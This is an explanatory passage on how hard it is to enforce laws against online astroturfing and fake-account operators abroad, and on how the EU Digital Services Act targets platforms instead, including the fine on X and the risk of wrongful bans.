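Laws work best against people with a business, property or licence in the country that passed them. Shein is based in Singapore, but it wants to keep selling to Americans. A Russia-based seller of fake likes has much less to lose from an American judgment. The US indicted the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians in 2018, but none of them has stood trial. Cooperation between countries can work when police can arrest the suspects, as in the Latvian raid on the SIM farm network.

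The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by regulating the platform instead of the operator. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, but it does not ban astroturfing itself. If the European Commission shows that a platform's efforts fell short, it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover without having to identify who ran the accounts.

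In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. One reason was that anyone could buy X's blue "verified" mark without a meaningful check, which made it harder for users to judge who was genuine. Another was that X had not given researchers proper access to public data, which they need to look for coordinated accounts. A year earlier, the Commission had opened an investigation into whether TikTok did enough to limit coordinated manipulation before Romania's presidential election, which a court annulled.

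Large fines could push platforms to remove accounts too readily, since they lose very little by wrongly banning a user. The act partly counters this by requiring platforms to give reasons for a suspension and let the user appeal. An immigrant whose fluent, AI-assisted posts looked automated could appeal, although the appeal goes first to the company that made the mistake.
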